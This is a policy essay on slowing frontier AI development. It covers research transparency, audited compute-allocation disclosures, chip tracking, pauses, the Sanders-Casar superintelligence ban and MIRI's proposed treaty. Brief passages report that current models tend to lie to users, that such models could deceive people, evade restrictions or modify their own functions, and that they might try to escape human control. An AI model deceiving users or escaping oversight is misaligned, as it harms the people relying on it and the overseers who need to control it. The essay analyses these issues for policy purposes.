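*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) lists the usual objections to transparency in AI, including harm to innovation, trade secrets, privacy and national security. Total research transparency provokes nearly all of these objections. Cotra acknowledges that the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. The AI Futures Project expects opposition from the leading developers and much of the executive branch.

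Not everyone at those companies is opposed. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who does not agree with the whole plan but loves its push to share information and make models widely available. Companies that are behind would also benefit from seeing the leaders' methods. But the companies that would lose the most from openness also have the most influence in Washington.

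Krier also argues, citing Epoch AI, that algorithms have become less important relative to compute, so the public should care less about seeing them. If that is right, publishing them would harm companies less too, because a competitor with the code but few chips could not do much with it.

The AI Futures Project itself raises a different problem, which it calls safety theater. Companies might avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests of how often their models misbehave, because they could no longer keep the results private. Outsiders could in principle rent chips and run the tests themselves, but they would need money and expertise, and a company's own staff usually know best where to look.

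### The American lead

Under total research transparency, the United States would lose much of its lead over China, as Cotra also acknowledges. The United States would keep some advantage from having more chips, but Plan A limits competition in compute as well.

Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that the Chinese government would find out what was happening anyway. He pointed out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is a good defense of the disclosures he was proposing then, which covered models' abilities and the arguments for their safety. It is a weaker defense of Plan A, which would also publish the code. Kokotajlo assumed that China would know about American progress even without the code, but a spy who learns that a company has built a much better model still has to find out how it was built.

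Secrecy may protect fewer methods than its defenders hope. The AI Futures Project estimated how much of companies' algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total research transparency and under two stricter designs.

| Design | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a secure site; others may get redacted reports | about 47% |
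| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | about 14% |

Even full openness does not release everything, because some progress consists of large datasets that stay in the data center. Filtered transparency is estimated to leak almost half of the algorithms, mainly because researchers remember what they have learned when they leave work. Moving from filtered to total transparency would release only another fifth. The project calls these estimates very rough and notes that its members are not security experts. The estimates also do not cover how quickly leaks would happen, and a method that takes two years to get out may be worth little by then.

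### Efficient algorithms and hidden projects

Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, treats leaks to covert projects as the main drawback of total research transparency. A government or company that was secretly breaking the rules could use every published advance. In its scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from small amounts of data. Because research records are open, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and begin to debate what to do. Any hidden project would learn of the advance just as quickly, and regulators could not undo that.

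The main proposed defense is to stop companies from developing such algorithms. Regulators would slow algorithmic progress and could ban especially dangerous lines of research. They would also favor methods that work well only at large scale, which are of little use to a project that has to hide its chips.

Some critics would instead penalize people for spreading advanced AI research, much as the law does for nuclear secrets. They fear that someone will publish a method so efficient that a small group could build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on large data centers would not cover. But restricting publication also has dangers. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other's knowledge. Restrictions would also make it harder for independent scientists to assess whether AI was safe.

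Much of this dispute depends on how far researchers can get without a lot of compute. If important advances mostly need large experiments, regulators can anticipate them, and a small group could not easily use them. If researchers can find and use them with little compute, openness is much more dangerous and limits on compute are much less effective. AI Futures Project's defense of openness therefore depends on an unanswered question. Its *Plan A*: *Suggestions For Further Work* lists this question among those that need more research, along with how to reward methods that work only at scale.

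Plan A recommends openness despite the risk of covert projects because it considers bad regulation the greater danger. Someone who worries more about covert projects should prefer filtered transparency. One of its authors has said that the plan could work with more limited research transparency.

### Why full openness needs an international deal

In August 2026, a month after releasing Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommended much less openness if the United States acts alone. Companies would publish their safety research, but not all their AI research.

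Under Plan A, China would have to publish its research too, and both countries would limit how fast they developed AI. A Chinese company that learned an American method could not use it to develop AI faster than the limit allowed. Each government could also check whether the other was keeping its promises. If only the United States published all its research, it would have none of these protections. Chinese companies could combine American methods with their own, reveal nothing and develop AI as fast as they liked. The American lead would shrink, and the government could not slow its own companies for as long without losing it.

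The project says this judgment depends on how much American research Chinese companies would steal anyway. If they already get most American algorithms, publishing the rest would give away little, and the United States could publish much more without waiting for a deal. Better security at American companies would therefore strengthen the case for keeping their research private until China agreed to publish as well.

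## Auditing how chips are used

A cap on research compute, a waiting period for new models or a duty to publish research works only if outsiders can tell whether a company is complying. According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using any others.

Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it used its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. In the process Dean and Larsen worked out, the company logs its computing jobs, sorts them into categories and publishes the totals, which the auditor then verifies.

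### From a log entry to a public table

The company would keep a database that accounts for every hour of chip time it uses. One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of work | R&D |
| Owner | mchen |
| Chip | GB200 |
| Chip-hours | 96,000 |
| Code and data | train.py, web-mix-v9 |

The file names suggest that an employee was training a model on text from the web. A full entry would also give the dates and link the job to any agent that launched it and any jobs or AI agents it started. An auditor who found one suspicious job could follow these links to the rest of the project.

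Other kinds of work need different fields. For customer use, the company would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether it later trained on the results. For use by its own staff, the entry would link to any research jobs the model launched.

In the second step, the company converts chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. If one GB200 counted as 2.5 H100s, the sample job would come to 240,000 H100-equivalent hours. A company with one million H100-equivalents has 336 million such hours in two weeks, so even this job would be about 0.07% of the total. People could not read every entry in a database of that size, so Dean and Larsen would have AI models do part of the sorting and people do the rest.

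The sorting decides which jobs count as capabilities work. For the company in Dean and Larsen's example, before any cap, it produces this public table:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
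| Idle | 7% |

In the third step, the company would publish the table, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates for different chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 of the projects that it had counted as having little effect on capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be included.

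A draw of 30 projects is likely to expose large errors. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, the chance of drawing at least one misfiled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If a fiftieth was misfiled, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would still have to recognize the project as misfiled from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later in a document that carries more serious liability for false statements, such as a financial disclosure. They expect the greater liability to make chief executives and boards check their staff's figures more carefully, though it would not stop an executive who was willing to lie.

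The fourth step, the outside audit, would set these reports apart from most of what AI companies publish now. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 model developers had made in public documents. Only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them.

### Jobs that are hard to classify

Some research makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly enough to include this research, but they admit they cannot define the boundary sharply. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot use the exempt category for work that greatly improves its models.

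Another sample entry records 12,400 chip-hours spent on a script called evals.py and a dataset called rl-envs-v2. The script's name suggests safety testing, but the dataset's name suggests reinforcement learning tasks, which a company could also use to train a model. The file names are not enough to tell testing from training, so an auditor would have to read the code and probably talk to the employee.

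*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that accounting rules should not discourage companies from reducing risk. Under the broad definition, companies might drop dual-purpose safety research to stay under a cap.

Any single rate for converting between types of chip is a simplification, because chips differ in memory and networking as well as arithmetic, and a chip that is good for serving customers may be a poor choice for training. Publishing the rates would at least let outsiders object to them.

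Some customers have agreements under which the AI company does not store their conversations. For these customers, the log would contain the account, the model and the amount of compute used, but no transcript, so the auditor could not tell whether the customer was doing AI research that would later reach the developer. Forcing companies to keep the transcripts would help the auditor but reduce the customers' privacy.

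The company would also report some chips as idle because they are spares, out of service or in new racks it has not started using. In the example, these amount to 70,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of what a 15% cap would allow for capabilities research, so an auditor could not just accept the company's figure. Since a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, electricity records would provide an independent check.

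### How much error a cap can tolerate

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their system is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Once the table determines how much research a company may do, the company has a strong reason to distort it. Dean and Larsen worry most about research run on compute that is missing from the company's logs, and about capabilities work recorded in the wrong category. Neither requires an explicit lie, since employees who want their projects to go ahead may settle every doubtful case in the company's favor.

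Dean and Larsen estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even when a company is under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is a forecast rather than the result of a trial at a real company, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the cap. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities might be using 21%. In Gan's model of research speed, this would shorten the delay from about nine months to about seven, which still leaves most of the benefit. But the AI Futures Project's August design allowed only 5% for capabilities, so the same error would let a company more than double its allowance. A very strict cap therefore requires much better audits than a moderate one.

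### Finding all the chips

An accurate log is of little use if the company has other chips that it doesn't disclose. For American developers, auditors could start with the companies that sell or rent out the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so auditors could compare their logs with their cloud providers' records of how many chip-hours they bought. Google owns its chips and designs many of them, so auditors would have to rely more on manufacturing records, electricity use and site visits.

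Public information on AI chips is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many leading chips the largest American cloud companies and Chinese customers own. Tying those chips to particular sites is harder. Epoch AI estimates that its separate database of chip clusters covered 10–20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025. It included less than 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of those that Nvidia designed for sale in China. A regulator would need confidential records, and IFP recommends that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keep track of sales of American chips.

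Sales records can also fail to show where a chip goes after the first buyer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. The routes included university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That was enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers by early 2026 standards.

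Plan A would need a much more complete count, because the United States and China would each have to assume that the other was trying to cheat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few companies design and make them. They would then look for the existing chips. Most are in data centers that are too big and use too much electricity to hide, and the manufacturers' customer records would lead to most of the others. Both countries would move the chips they found to licensed data centers, and each could send auditors to the other's.

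Plan A estimates that this search could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would still be a lot of computing power. The five developers in the table near the start used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of the world's AI compute. On those figures, 1.5% of the world total would have been at least 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's fleet two years earlier.

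A project of that size would still be far smaller than the ones the two governments were monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's calculations suggest that a government using all its hidden chips for dangerous AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The search would therefore give the two governments a limited time to make AI safe.

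That period could be shorter than expected if the hidden project used algorithms that Plan A's open research had made public. The 98.5% also depends on each government giving the other access to records and sites. If the United States acted alone, it would know much less about China's chips. It would probably find it easier to track its own companies' chips, because those companies would have to hide a secret fleet from investors, tax authorities and their own employees.

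### Rules on where chips are

Most current legislative work on chip tracking aims to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to the annual defense bill, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies and "ping-based" location signals.

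In a ping-based system, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the area down. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it.

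Nvidia has since partly confirmed this. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company plans location verification for cloud companies outside the United States but has not given a start date. CSET estimates that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to tell whether a chip has left the country, but not which building it is in.

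In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose "periodic" inspections as the method. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can prepare for them.

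A November rule from the Commerce Department restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule also requires licenses for five more countries.

These measures would do little to enforce a cap on American developers. The Chip Security Act covers chips that have left the United States, but much of the research that a national cap would limit happens in the country. Regulators also can't tell from a chip's location whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

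### Hardware that checks the logs

A company could alter logs stored on its own computers, so several research groups are designing equipment that would give auditors evidence the company could not easily change. One component is a network tap, a device that copies data as it passes through a cable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) finds taps most practical on the connections between a data center and the outside world, where they would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Tapping the links between chips inside the building is harder because those links carry far more data.

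*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines taps with spot checks. The equipment records the work and stores a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered it. Later, the auditor picks records at random and the company must produce them. A separate computer with no outside connection repeats the work and compares the results. The auditor learns whether the records are genuine without taking the company's secrets out of the building.

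This design does not require both sides to trust the AI chips, and random sampling limits how much work the auditor has to repeat. But the design cannot find undeclared data centers, so it still depends on tracing the chips.

According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, equipment like this could prove, for example, that certain chips only run models and do not train them, that the model running on them has passed particular tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, which is building such tools, wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Proving that chips only run models would be only partly useful for a research cap, because a company can run models for its own research as well as for customers.

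### A consortium and a test data center

IFP wants the federal government to speed this work up. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would run prize competitions with philanthropic money, arrange the construction of one fully verifiable data center, and coordinate test sites where government, companies and nonprofits could try out hardware. IFP also wants two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to start their own programs, and intelligence agencies to work on ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' cooperation.

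A test data center would be especially useful because people could try to cheat in it. One team could run forbidden research while another looked for it, which would produce a measured error rate to replace guesses like Dean and Larsen's 6%. Companies could also find out how much the equipment slowed their work before any law required them to use it.

The government would need auditors as well as equipment. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Funding is one threat to their independence. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI models to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, with credits paid for by OpenAI, the company under investigation. For routine audits, the government could charge all developers a fee and choose the auditors itself.

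### Does every limit need an audit like this?

Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI without shutting off the chips altogether depends on these audits. The need is clearest for a compute cap, but hidden chips would also undermine a waiting period. If training runs need government approval, someone has to check for unapproved ones.

Lifland extends the argument to rules that only require safety measures, such as monitoring software. A company could switch the software off on chips that nobody was watching. If the company failed to meet the requirement, the government would presumably order it to stop or slow some of its work, and would then need to verify that it had complied with that order too. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

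The argument is persuasive for strict limits, which a company would gain a lot by breaking, but less so for mild ones. A company that promises to wait 14 days gains little by cheating, and the risk that an employee would expose it may be enough to deter it. Dean and Larsen still see value in beginning early, because competitors would have better grounds to believe a company that said it was slowing down, and a later law could build on a procedure that companies had already tested.

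Critics doubt that the tools are ready. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the LessWrong writer David (in Somerville), who claims no expertise, thinks governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. Astral Codex Ten's July account of Plan A put the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away.

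AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could begin with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those jobs were capabilities research. This would miss small experiments, but it does not require new hardware.

The two sides are partly describing different tasks. Rival governments need hardware that works even when each expects the other to cheat. An American regulator with the right legal powers could demand records, question employees and punish false answers, so it could start auditing American companies using logs and cloud bills while engineers developed the hardware. Even on the slower estimate, the hardware would be ready before October 2028, when SB 27 would first require independent verification.

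Even if the equipment worked perfectly, the share of compute that goes to research would not be a measure of danger. As training methods improve, a company can keep its share at 15% and still produce much more capable models each year. The share also doesn't show whether a model would try to escape human control, which Cotra says nobody yet has a settled way to measure. An audit could confirm that a company had moved chips to safety research without showing that the research was any good. Governments would still need to test the models and have rules for what happens when one fails.

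## Bans and halts

Research caps and waiting periods slow the development of more capable AI models, while a halt stops it until the government has written rules or researchers can show that it is safe to continue. Proposals range in strictness from a pause that the US government could order almost immediately to an international agreement that might last for decades.

### A temporary pause

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested four ways to pace AI. The simplest is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies keep for their own use. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use 100% of their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would have to leave chips idle if customers did not need them.

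Dean and Larsen's example company, with one million H100-equivalents, would have to take 680,000 of them off research. If customers wanted all of these chips, the computing available to customers would nearly quadruple, even after a proportional increase in misuse checks. If demand stayed the same, three quarters of the company's chips would sit unused, including those already idle.

A pause is easier to audit than a cap because nobody has to decide which research improves capabilities. Auditors would mainly need to check that the work for customers was genuine and that the company was not training on the results. But a pause would also stop safety research on the company's own chips. The AI Futures Project would like to allow that research, though auditors would then have to distinguish it from capabilities research.

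The project identifies two main loopholes. A company that expected the pause could generate training data in advance and use it afterwards. Its engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, which would make reinforcement learning more efficient once training resumed.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could pause training with almost no preparation, but it treats the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. If dangerous capabilities still seem far enough away, the project suggests skipping the pause and starting with minimum compute shares or a waiting period.

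### Hard limits built into chips

A pause relies on auditors to notice violations. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) considers ways to build limits into the hardware. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people at every kind of intellectual work.

Aguirre argues that governments should above all prohibit a runaway advance to superintelligence, and that the ban needs clear definitions and practical ways to verify and enforce it. Aguirre would have strong institutions manage powerful general models case by case rather than ban them, because these models already exist and raise many borderline questions.

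Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can add security features like those that make a stolen phone useless to the thief. One such feature would let a chip connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Another would stop the chip after a licensed number of operations until the authority renewed its permission. A chip could also shut down outside an approved location, or run a model no faster than a set speed.

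The meter matters because a limit on cluster size only slows a developer down. At the price and efficiency assumed earlier, each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second in training, so a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 months. A licensed limit on total compute stops the run at a fixed point, however long the developer waits.

A national government would have to require these features in new chips, set up a licensing authority and find another way to control chips without the features. Aguirre points out that a developer can usually escape a local ban by moving, so the government could not enforce the prohibition alone. The licensing authority could also switch off models by withholding permission, including models unrelated to superintelligence.

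### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers two kinds of superintelligence: systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

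An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold that included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The change matters because AI would probably match people at many tasks well before it surpassed them at most tasks.

Either definition leaves a practical difficulty. A regulator cannot safely test whether a system is able to overthrow humanity, and by the time the answer was obvious it would be too late to enforce a ban. The bill therefore also prohibits systems with certain warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability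 to

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive people;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and the ban on deployment would cover use inside a company.

Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold as the EU's, so it would affect developers well behind the frontier. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how fast the government hired staff and wrote rules rather than on any finding about safety. A dispute over the department's budget could prolong the pause, and an administration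 that wanted AI companies to resume work could rush the rules.

Afterwards, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a federal charter. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The sponsors' summary says the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. An expert advisory board would assist the department, which would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

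People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. These penalties are far heavier than SB 27's fines. A company might treat a fine as a cost of staying ahead, but its executives are unlikely to accept prison for the same reason.

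Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. That answers part of the objection, since existing tools can still help with medicine, but the permanent ban would rule out any discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

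Some people who want stronger regulation also think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports creating an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Marcus was responding to the announcement on September 3, before the sponsors released the full bill.

### Would the bill ban today's AI?

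Reason argues that the precursor clause would outlaw models that people already use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they announced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Lawyers could dispute whether that share amounts to automating research. They would have less room to dispute deception, since the MIRI researchers behind the proposed international agreement report that current models, especially reasoning models, tend to lie to their users.

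Supporters could reply that this is intentional. The sponsors cite these abilities as reasons to act, and a ban that waited for something worse might come too late. But that does not help a researcher who needs to know what is legal. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Because the bill also prohibits possession, it might apply to someone who had downloaded a model to their own computer.

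Congress could make the clause more precise by replacing "greatly accelerate" with the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra explains that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Companies and courts would then have a specific number to dispute, although METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate it. The clause would probably still cover Anthropic's current models.

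### Casar's narrower ban

In November, a day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. It would apply only until the situation was under better control.

When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. What the narrower ban prohibits would depend largely on the definition. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute says the term often means fully automating AI research, with no need for human intervention. People at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so a ban with this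 definition would prohibit very little today. A company could also keep avoiding the ban by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee no longer understood the work.

The precursor clause's wording would cover far more, probably including tools that help researchers write code. Amodei's waiting period avoids drawing a line between these extremes. A skinny bill could try to avoid drawing one too, for example by banning autonomous AI research above a stated amount of compute, but it would then need the same audits as a research cap.

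### MIRI's proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four people at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's authorities would enforce the following limits, which are based on the size of training rather than a list of dangerous traits. The costs use the prices assumed earlier.

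| Training compute | Rule | Approximate cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Under $25,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only | $25,000 to $2.5 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Over $2.5 million |

The upper limit is a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold and a hundredth of SB 53's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is over the limit, so its developer could not train another like it. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low. Governments could change the numbers during negotiations or later.

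Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary businesses. At the training speed assumed earlier, a cluster that size would need about a month to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and eight years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. An unmonitored owner could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily.

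For the United States, joining would mean much more than passing a ban. The government would have to

- make large training runs a crime and create an authority to approve smaller ones;
- find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and intelligence work, and have their owners move them;
- give inspectors continuing physical access to data centers, at least until chips can reliably report their own use;
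- let China satisfy itself that American companies and agencies were complying;
- restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Members could then use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare these means to past interventions against violations of arms control agreements.

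The halt has no fixed end. Before lifting it, governments might require years of demonstrated success in alignment research, wide agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

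The agreement would also let data centers keep operating, so a country that left it could restart large training runs quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more and give others time to intervene, but people would lose most of the AI services they already use.

### Stopping dangerous research

The agreement also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the limits harder to verify. The first category could include a paper on a more efficient training algorithm, and the second might include a method for training one large model across many small, scattered clusters. By contrast, total research transparency would require companies to publish both.

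Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They propose them anyway because limits on compute fail if algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval, on 16 chips, in about a month. At IFP's tenfold rate, the same drop would take two years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to train it, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor those even if they could.

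Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Someone might find an approach quite different from today's neural networks that needs much less compute. Regulators might get little warning of either. Lowering compute limits on a schedule could help a government keep up with steady improvement, but would not protect it from a sudden jump.

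Governments would enforce the prohibition through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough to track. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the agreement allows, since a new algorithm would show that somebody had done forbidden research.

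Critics worry that research bans would restrict speech and inquiry. Scher and colleagues answer that countries already restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that the United States limits the publication of nuclear research. They would keep the prohibition narrow and make explicit exceptions for specialized uses such as self-driving cars. They expect little effect on other fields, though the rules might have to be fairly broad within AI.

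Nuclear research is an imperfect precedent because much useful AI work improves models in general. Safety research often does too, and the halt can end only if alignment researchers succeed. A company that misclassifies a project uses up some of its allowance under a compute cap, but could be committing a crime under a research ban. Cautious researchers might avoid the experiments that the agreement most depends on, so governments would have to rule quickly on what is legal and perhaps license laboratories for the difficult cases.

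Because MIRI's agreement would suppress research rather than publish it, a hidden project could not read about an efficient algorithm in public records. It would have to discover the algorithm independently, but outsiders might not know if it did. The approach therefore depends on whether governments can keep track of everyone able to make such a discovery.

### Has AI outgrown the plan?

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before anyone had trained AI that could substantially automate AI research. Once such a model exists, people can use it to look for better algorithms without training anything large. Governments would then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

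The paper dates from November 2025. By the following August, Anthropic's models were doing a quarter of its research work with little supervision, so governments that adopted the plan now would probably need those extra controls. They might bar the most capable existing models from AI research, as a waiting period does for new ones, but indefinitely. Inspectors would then need to know what the models were doing, as well as whether the chips were training or answering questions. According to the paper, the plan depends on research continuing to need large amounts of compute, and delay could make it unworkable.

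### Missing political will

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Support for limits on AI has grown in 2026, but support for a halt of this kind has not grown much. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cappelletti reported that even the Sanders-Casar bill, which needs no foreign government's consent, was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on weaker rules.

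The MIRI authors believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. They may overestimate what understanding alone can do. Marcus has called for AI regulation since at least 2023 but still opposes a permanent national ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their bill and asked for "a more measured approach".

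A better argument for writing the agreement now is that governments sometimes change their minds quickly after a disaster, and negotiators would then have a draft to work from. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries. A government could take those first steps, including an inventory of its country's chips, before deciding whether it wanted a halt.

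## Rising limits compared with a ban

Many people who think AI is advancing dangerously fast favor an iterative regime, in which companies still build more capable models, but in supervised steps, and governments revise the rules as evidence comes in. A restrictive regime, such as MIRI's agreement, forbids further development until researchers meet a demanding condition, or forbids it forever. The two can look alike for years, because the best-known iterative plan includes a long pause and MIRI would eventually lift its halt. The main difference is how sure governments have to be before they allow the next step.

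### Plan A's stages

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project imagines that the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies in this scenario would have built it in 2030.

| Period | Limit on AI |
|---|---|
| From 2029 | The two countries agree not to race to superintelligence and start monitoring each other's data centers |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together |
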